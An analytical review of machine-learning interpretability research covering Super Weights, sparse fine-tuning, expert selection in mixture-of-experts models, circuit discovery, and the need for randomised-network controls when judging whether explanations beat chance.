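Some weights are so important that deleting just one can wreck a language model. These Super Weights, as Yu and colleagues named them, lie in the down-projections of MLPs, where a large weight multiplies a very large activation and produces a spike in the output. Yu and colleagues found them by running a model once on a piece of text and looking for these spikes.

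Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, deleted the known Super Weights in five models. In OLMo-1B, which has 1.28 billion parameters, setting two weights to zero raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to guessing. In Mistral-7B, deleting a single weight reduced accuracy to 25.6%.

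In five other models, they instead deleted the two largest weights they could find in the down-projections, and the models hardly changed. They take this as evidence that not every language model depends on Super Weights. But they chose these weights by a different method, so they may have missed the critical ones. The result does show that a weight can be very large without being critical. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the unharmed models, were about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

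Subramanian and colleagues then tested whether Super Weights are good weights to train. They ranked OLMo-1B's weights by magnitude, trained only the top ones on ARC-Easy, and froze the rest:

| Weights trained | Number | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% |
| Largest | 100 | 25.30% |
| Largest | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| Largest | 8,192 | about 25% |
| Largest 4,096 and their neighbours | 36,864 | 25.59% |
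| Random, in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| LoRA on the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

In the larger OLMo-7B, training the largest weights lowered accuracy from 73.3% to about 26%. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that a weight can be important even if it can't be trained in isolation, and that the drop in accuracy comes specifically from training Super Weights.

However, most of the weights they trained weren't Super Weights. When they ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 passages of text, nine positions produced the largest spikes every time, and only 58 positions did so even once. So at least 42 of the top 100 weights, and more than 99% of the top 8,192, were large but not Super Weights. The paper's limitations section describes the trained weights as those Yu and colleagues identified, but that can't be right for the larger sets, because the known list for OLMo-1B has only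 two weights.

The random weights in the table are a disjoint baseline, since they exclude the Super Weights, but they aren't matched by magnitude. So the collapse could come from training a few critical weights or from training large weights in general. Training the largest 4,096 without the nine consistent ones would help separate these explanations. The type of matrix may also differ, because only 52 of the 100 largest weights are in down-projections.

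All the training runs used a learning rate of 0.0001, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. A rate close to zero would have left accuracy at about 60.65% whichever weights were trained, so the collapse must depend partly on the learning rate. The same step also changes the output much more for some weights than for others. Changing a weight by 0.01 changes the output by 10 if the weight's input is 1,000, but by only 0.01 if the input is 1.

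The paper's theory implies that the loss has much sharper curvature at Super Weights, which would call for a lower learning rate. When Subramanian and colleagues trained the 4,096 largest weights along with their neighbours, the training loss rose from 2 to 202, a typical sign that the steps are too large.

A learning rate of 0.0001 may have been too low for the random weights. Xu and Zhang trained 13,000 random weights in OPT-1.3B, which is about the same size as OLMo-1B, and got the best results with a learning rate of 0.01 or 0.1. The random weights may therefore have seemed safe to train partly because training them changed the model so little.

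Subramanian and colleagues measured curvature in a small Qwen model. On average, it was 2.5 times as high at large weights as at random ones, but the median ratio was 0.86. Most large weights were therefore no more sensitive than random ones, while a few were far more sensitive. This fits the idea that a handful of weights caused the collapse, although the measurements come from a different model.

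The random result also comes from a single draw and a single seed. Standard LoRA on the attention layers scored 66.88% in one run but averaged 62.90% over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.45. An error of about 4 points could explain the 3.5-point gain from training random weights, but not the 38-point gap between random weights and the largest ones, so training the largest weights at this rate clearly ruins these models.

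Subramanian and colleagues argue that sparse training does worse than LoRA because training k of a model's N weights covers only k/N of the directions that fine-tuning needs. For 8,192 weights in OLMo-1B, that is 0.0006%. But this assumes that fine-tuning has to follow one particular set of directions. Xu and Zhang's largest model came within a point of full fine-tuning when they trained only 0.001% of its weights, which suggests that many different sets of directions work.

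LoRA's own updates don't seem to have anything like Super Weights. Subramanian and colleagues found the 1,000 largest entries in a trained LoRA update, froze the rows and columns that produce them, and trained again. With these frozen, OLMo-1B averaged 62.77% accuracy over three seeds, compared with 62.72% without freezing.

### Choosing experts by subject

Marsili and colleagues had more success selecting whole experts in models that process both text and images. Their method, ExpertLens, estimates which subject an expert handles rather than how much damage removing it would do. The router stores a list of numbers for each expert and sends a token to the experts whose lists best match the token's activations. ExpertLens passes each list through the model's output layer to find the ten tokens it matches best, and selects the expert if a language model judges that at least nine of them belong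 to a given subject.

In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which has 6,144 experts, ExpertLens selected 2,768 for mathematics, 1,103 for medicine and 1,290 for remote sensing (questions about satellite and aerial images). Marsili and colleagues trained the model on the three subjects in that order and measured its accuracy on each one straight after training on it. They averaged three seeds, with a new random draw for each:

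| Parameters trained | Mathematics | Medicine | Remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertLens selection | 64.6% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| Random experts, full pool | 60.8% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| Whole model | 63.8% | 53.6% | 51.6% |
| LoRA | 55.8% | 52.0% | 49.4% |

ExpertLens beat random draws from the full pool in every subject, though by only 0.6 points in remote sensing. Random draws that excluded its selections matched ExpertLens in mathematics but did worse in medicine and remote sensing.

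The two mathematics results are hard to reconcile. ExpertLens beat random draws from the full pool by 3.8 points. It chose about 45% of the experts, so if the experts' contributions were additive, it should have beaten draws that excluded its choices by about seven points, but it had no lead over them. With only three draws, the full-pool draws may have scored low by chance. In any case, other experts evidently worked just as well for mathematics.

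The evidence is stronger for medicine, where ExpertLens beat both random baselines. It also beat random draws from the full pool on a second model, Kimi-VL, by 4.9 points in medicine, 2.6 in remote sensing and 1.3 in mathematics.

On the Qwen model, a simple rule did almost as well as ExpertLens. Training the experts that the router used most often on a subject gave an average accuracy of 56.0% after the whole sequence, against 56.5% for ExpertLens. Unlike ExpertLens, the rule needs examples of each subject.

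This near-tie suggests why selection might help more with experts than with scattered weights. Training an expert that rarely receives medical images can do little to improve results on medical tasks. In an ordinary layer, every token passes through all the weights, so training even a random set of them can affect the result.

Marsili and colleagues also trained parts of the model that all tokens share: the router, the query, key and value projections, and the output layer. Training these parts made a bigger difference than the choice of experts did. In mathematics, training the selected experts alone gave 52.2%, and training the shared parts as well gave 66.1%. They didn't train the shared parts alone, so it isn't clear how much the experts' training contributed to the 66.1%.

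Every method used a learning rate of 0.00001. Using the same rate is reasonable for comparing sets of experts, since each set has the same number and kind of parameters. But the rate was probably too low for LoRA, which usually did best at ten to a hundred times that rate in Xu and Zhang's experiments. So part of ExpertLens's 8.8-point lead over LoRA in mathematics may come from the learning rate.

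## Can circuit and weight-level explanations be told from chance?

A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly carries out one task, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quote mark. Claiming to have found a circuit goes further than ranking weights by importance, because the circuit's parts are meant to explain how the network does the task. Researchers have found circuits by hand and, more recently, with automatic searches. An automatic search compares a huge number of possible circuits, so the one it picks can easily beat a random selection of the same size, even in a network that has learned nothing. Testing for this requires running the same search on a randomised network as a control.

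### How a learned mask finds a circuit

Researchers define a circuit by treating the network as a graph, keeping some of its nodes and edges, and switching off the rest. The nodes may be attention heads and MLPs, or smaller units such as neurons, and each edge carries one node's output to another.

Researchers replace the missing signals with zeros, each node's average activation, or activations from a similar prompt that lacks the crucial information. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which a model should continue with a number above 73. Changing 1973 to 1901 removes that restriction. A circuit is faithful if it still behaves like the full network after the replacement.

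A learned mask, like the ones Chang and colleagues used to locate memorised text, automates the search for a circuit. Each node has an adjustable number and stays on while that number is positive. The search adjusts these numbers until a small circuit reaches a target error on the task. An on/off switch has no useful slope, so the search uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. This is a form of training, even though the model's weights never change.

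### Accurate subnetworks in untrained networks

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, showed how much a mask can achieve by itself. They gave image classifiers random weights, never changed them, and learned only which ones to keep. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives each weight w a score s and uses the highest-scoring k% of the weights in each layer. If w carries a signal Z into a neuron whose total input is I, the score changes by

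s ← s − α · w · Z · ∂L/∂I,

where L is the loss and α is the learning rate. The product w · Z is what the weight adds to the neuron's input, and its score rises if that addition would lower the loss. With w = 0.5, Z = 2, a slope of −0.3 and α = 0.1, the score rises by 0.03. Unused weights get updates too, so they can return later.

For a weight in use, Z · ∂L/∂I is the ordinary gradient, so each edge-popup update is a signed version of the first-order Taylor score. SNIP computes that score once before training, while edge-popup accumulates it over 100 epochs.

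On ImageNet, with 30% of the weights kept, the untrained subnetworks reached these accuracies:

| Network | Weights from a normal distribution | Weights of equal size, random signs | Full network, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 61.71% | 68.6% | 76.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 67.95% | 73.3% | 78.1% |

The best subnetwork of Wide ResNet-50 used 20.6 million random weights and matched a trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million. On the easier CIFAR-10 images, a wide enough random network contained a subnetwork as accurate as the full network after training. *Slot Machines* (2021) describes a related method that selects one of two fixed random values for each connection and reached 97.0% accuracy on handwritten digits.

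These subnetworks work because a mask can hold a lot of information. A mask that keeps 30% of 69 million weights can encode about 61 million bits. Accuracy was highest when edge-popup kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range with the most possible masks. Wider networks also gave better subnetworks when the number of kept weights was held fixed.

A mask search can produce a working circuit from a trained model by combining parts that the model normally uses for something else. The direct control is to run the same search on an untrained network of the same design, with the same task and budget. A milder control shuffles the trained weights within each matrix, which preserves their values but destroys their arrangement.

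Ramanujan and colleagues kept millions of weights, while a circuit may have only a few dozen nodes, so their results don't show that small circuits are equally easy to create. But there are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000. Whether any of them solves a task by chance depends on the task and the network, so researchers need to run the control for each case.

Randomised networks have a longer history in input attribution. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and separately trained classifiers on shuffled labels. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should, but those from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed when the weights were randomised and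 looked much like the output of an edge detector. The maps from integrated gradients still looked similar, but the signs of their scores no longer agreed with the originals. Binder and colleagues (2023) replied that such tests can mislead, because randomising the upper layers leaves the activations below them intact. Strongly active channels will probably still influence the output, so even a good explanation may change only partly. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps can easily pass, which makes the test a poor way to rank methods.

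Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze parts of sparse autoencoders at or near random values and trained the rest. The partly frozen autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

### Known circuits against random ones

Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. Two belong to transformers that a tool called Tracr compiles from short programs, so the true circuit follows from the program. Researchers had found the other four by hand in trained models:

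- The induction circuit repeats an earlier pattern, such as completing a second "Durs" with "ley".
- The indirect-object circuit completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- The greater-than circuit handles prompts like the one about the war.
- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function.

The indirect-object and greater-than circuits are in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and the other two are in toy transformers.

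Shi and colleagues first applied three strict tests. Equivalence requires that the circuit and the full model each outscore the other 40% to 60% of the time. Independence requires that the scores of the network without the circuit be unrelated to those of the full model. Minimality requires that removing any edge of the circuit matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit for comparison.

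| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing a test means only that no fault was detected. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real faults, so the failures are stronger evidence than the passes. They could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, and a fifth of the edges of the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

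The random baseline was easier to beat. Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits of each size by adding random paths from the model's input to its output. To pass, a published circuit had to be more faithful than 90% of random circuits at a 5% significance level, which meant beating at least 96 of the 100. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, and the docstring and induction circuits passed against ones 30% as large as the model.

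Beating such large random circuits is less impressive than it sounds, because losing one essential edge may be enough to break a task. A random circuit that includes each edge with 90% probability will contain every one of 50 particular edges only about 0.5% of the time.

Shi and colleagues also found that removing any of the four circuits did more harm than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model (a disjoint baseline). When they drew the random circuits from the whole model, removing the docstring circuit was no longer clearly more harmful than removing random ones. For the greater-than and indirect-object circuits, replacing all the model's signals with those from the altered prompt did less harm than replacing only the circuit's. This didn't happen when they replaced the signals with zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough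 to judge its quality.

These comparisons show that the published circuits are far from arbitrary parts of a trained model. But none of them includes a randomised network, and the random circuits were drawn without any search. A mask that edge-popup finds in an untrained network would also beat random masks on that network, so beating random circuits doesn't show that training produced the circuit.

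### Circuits in weight-sparse models

In 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make circuits simpler by changing how models train. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then used learned masks to find the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, replacing the activations of nodes outside the circuit with their averages.

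The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same loss on the training text. One circuit for closing quotations had 12 nodes and nine edges. The circuits could do their tasks alone, and deleting them severely damaged the model's performance.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by detecting opening brackets and averaging that signal over the preceding text. If the unpruned model works the same way, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list too early. The unpruned model did make this mistake. This is stronger evidence than the circuit's own accuracy, because a circuit that was only an artifact of the search would be unlikely to lead to a correct prediction about the unpruned model's errors.

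The comparison with dense models shows that sparse training leads to smaller circuits. It doesn't show how small a circuit the same search would find by chance in a sparse network with random weights, which we would need to know to judge whether 12 nodes is surprisingly few.

When another researcher repeated the experiment in 2026 with models trained on simple stories, the sparse models again had smaller circuits in most cases. But the search also found circuits for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a rule it had no reason to have learned. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing "he" or "she". This control randomises the task and keeps the trained network. The threefold difference suggests that the model's real abilities make a circuit easier to find,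 but a small, accurate circuit can evidently exist without a real ability behind it.

Some circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the model. In one task, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people named in a sentence. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. Of 100 searches with different random starts, 77 reached the target error. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those cases right. The replication replaced missing activations with zeros instead of averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. It didn't search for circuits in an untrained network.

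High scores on a circuit benchmark can be misleading in a similar way. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a single ranking of a model's parts by picking a new random number at each training step and keeping roughly that many of the top-ranked parts. The method leads a public benchmark with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under the curve of the circuit's performance, relative to the full model's, as the circuit grows from 0.1% of the parts to all of them.

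A random ranking scores about 0.25, because its circuits' performance stays near zero until they include half the model, then rises to one as they grow to the whole. A ranking whose circuits matched the model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer over the alternative several times more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues point out this flaw and add a measure that counts correct choices and rewards small circuits. They also find that rankings learned on one arithmetic task work on related ones, which is harder to explain if the search produced a new, spurious circuit each time. The score of 0.25 is the chance level only for random rankings of a trained model, and a search on an untrained model could score much higher.

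### Parts that cancel out

A pruned circuit can also leave out components that matter when their effects cancel. If one component adds 5 to a signal and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a search that removes everything outside the circuit at once would leave both out. But removing either one alone would shift the signal by 5.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) addresses this question with a method developed at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each the product of one column and one row, like a rank-1 LoRA update. A second network estimates how much each subcomponent matters for each token. The method trains the subcomponents so that the unimportant ones can be weakened or removed in any combination without changing the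 output much. It tests some combinations at random and uses gradients to look for the most damaging ones.

When the method was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 10,000 subcomponents were in use, but each token needed only 205 on average. Randomly removing the others raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training computation.

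The search for damaging combinations was much harder to withstand. The table shows how far the model's predictions moved from the originals, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions:

| Steps spent searching for a damaging combination | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the supposedly unimportant subcomponents could make the predictions far worse than guessing. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, and a search with enough freedom may add up many small errors that would never coincide in practice. Still, testing with random removal alone would have made the decomposition look much more reliable.

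Random removal in the trained model tests whether the important subcomponents are sufficient. Decomposing an untrained model with the same method would instead test how few subcomponents per token and how much robustness the method can achieve when there is no learned structure to find.

### Can a single weight have a meaning?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) look for a short description of when each weight matters. They delete a weight and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes 100 candidate rules for recognising those tokens, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".

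To score a rule, they delete the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the rule applies. Suppose deleting the weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.001. The recovery is then 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else instead reduces the increase to 0.008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, here 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half the tokens.

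A rule that applied to a random share p of the tokens would recover about p of the effect, so its expected score is p, which can't exceed 0.5. But the best of 100 rules can score higher by luck, especially for a weight with a tiny effect. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested the winning rule again on ten new samples of text. In the strictest version, the average score had to be at least 0.75 and reliably above a baseline for uninterpretable weights. The percentages cover only weights that aren't zero:

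| Model | Same text | New text | Strict test on ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse story model has less than twice as many interpretable weights as the dense one on the original text, but more than six times as many under the strict test. Most of the dense models' apparent successes were due to the text sample. The percentages varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

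The chance level here is calculated for random rules, and all four networks are trained. A sparse network with random weights would be a useful addition. Each neuron in a sparse model receives only a few signals, so its weights might affect a narrow set of tokens even before training. If many of the weights in this untrained network passed the same test, sparsity itself would explain part of the result.

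A weight with a clear effect can still make the model worse. Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic examined such weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). They rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as 331 million "virtual weights", which are direct connections between tokens, internal features and possible outputs. Because many connections share a small set of parameters, some have values that serve no purpose. For example, the largest connection from the token "IN" to a next token makes "utions" more likely, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text.

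The average rise in loss when a virtual weight is removed measures how helpful that weight is. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude, so a large magnitude was poor evidence that a connection served a purpose. A score based on how much a weight changes the model's predictions worked much better. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the lowest scores raised the loss by only about 0.01, and the score outperformed magnitude at every level of pruning.

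In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. About 55% of those with any effect were helpful, close to the 50% expected if helping and harming were equally likely. The difference in the size of the effects was much greater, with the total benefit about 13 times the total harm.

Turner and his colleagues compared their pruning score with magnitude, but not with random removal, and they didn't repeat the measurements on an untrained network. Random removal would show how much of the 70% the model could lose when no score is used to choose the weights. An untrained network would show how many weights appear helpful before any training, and how large their benefits appear to be.
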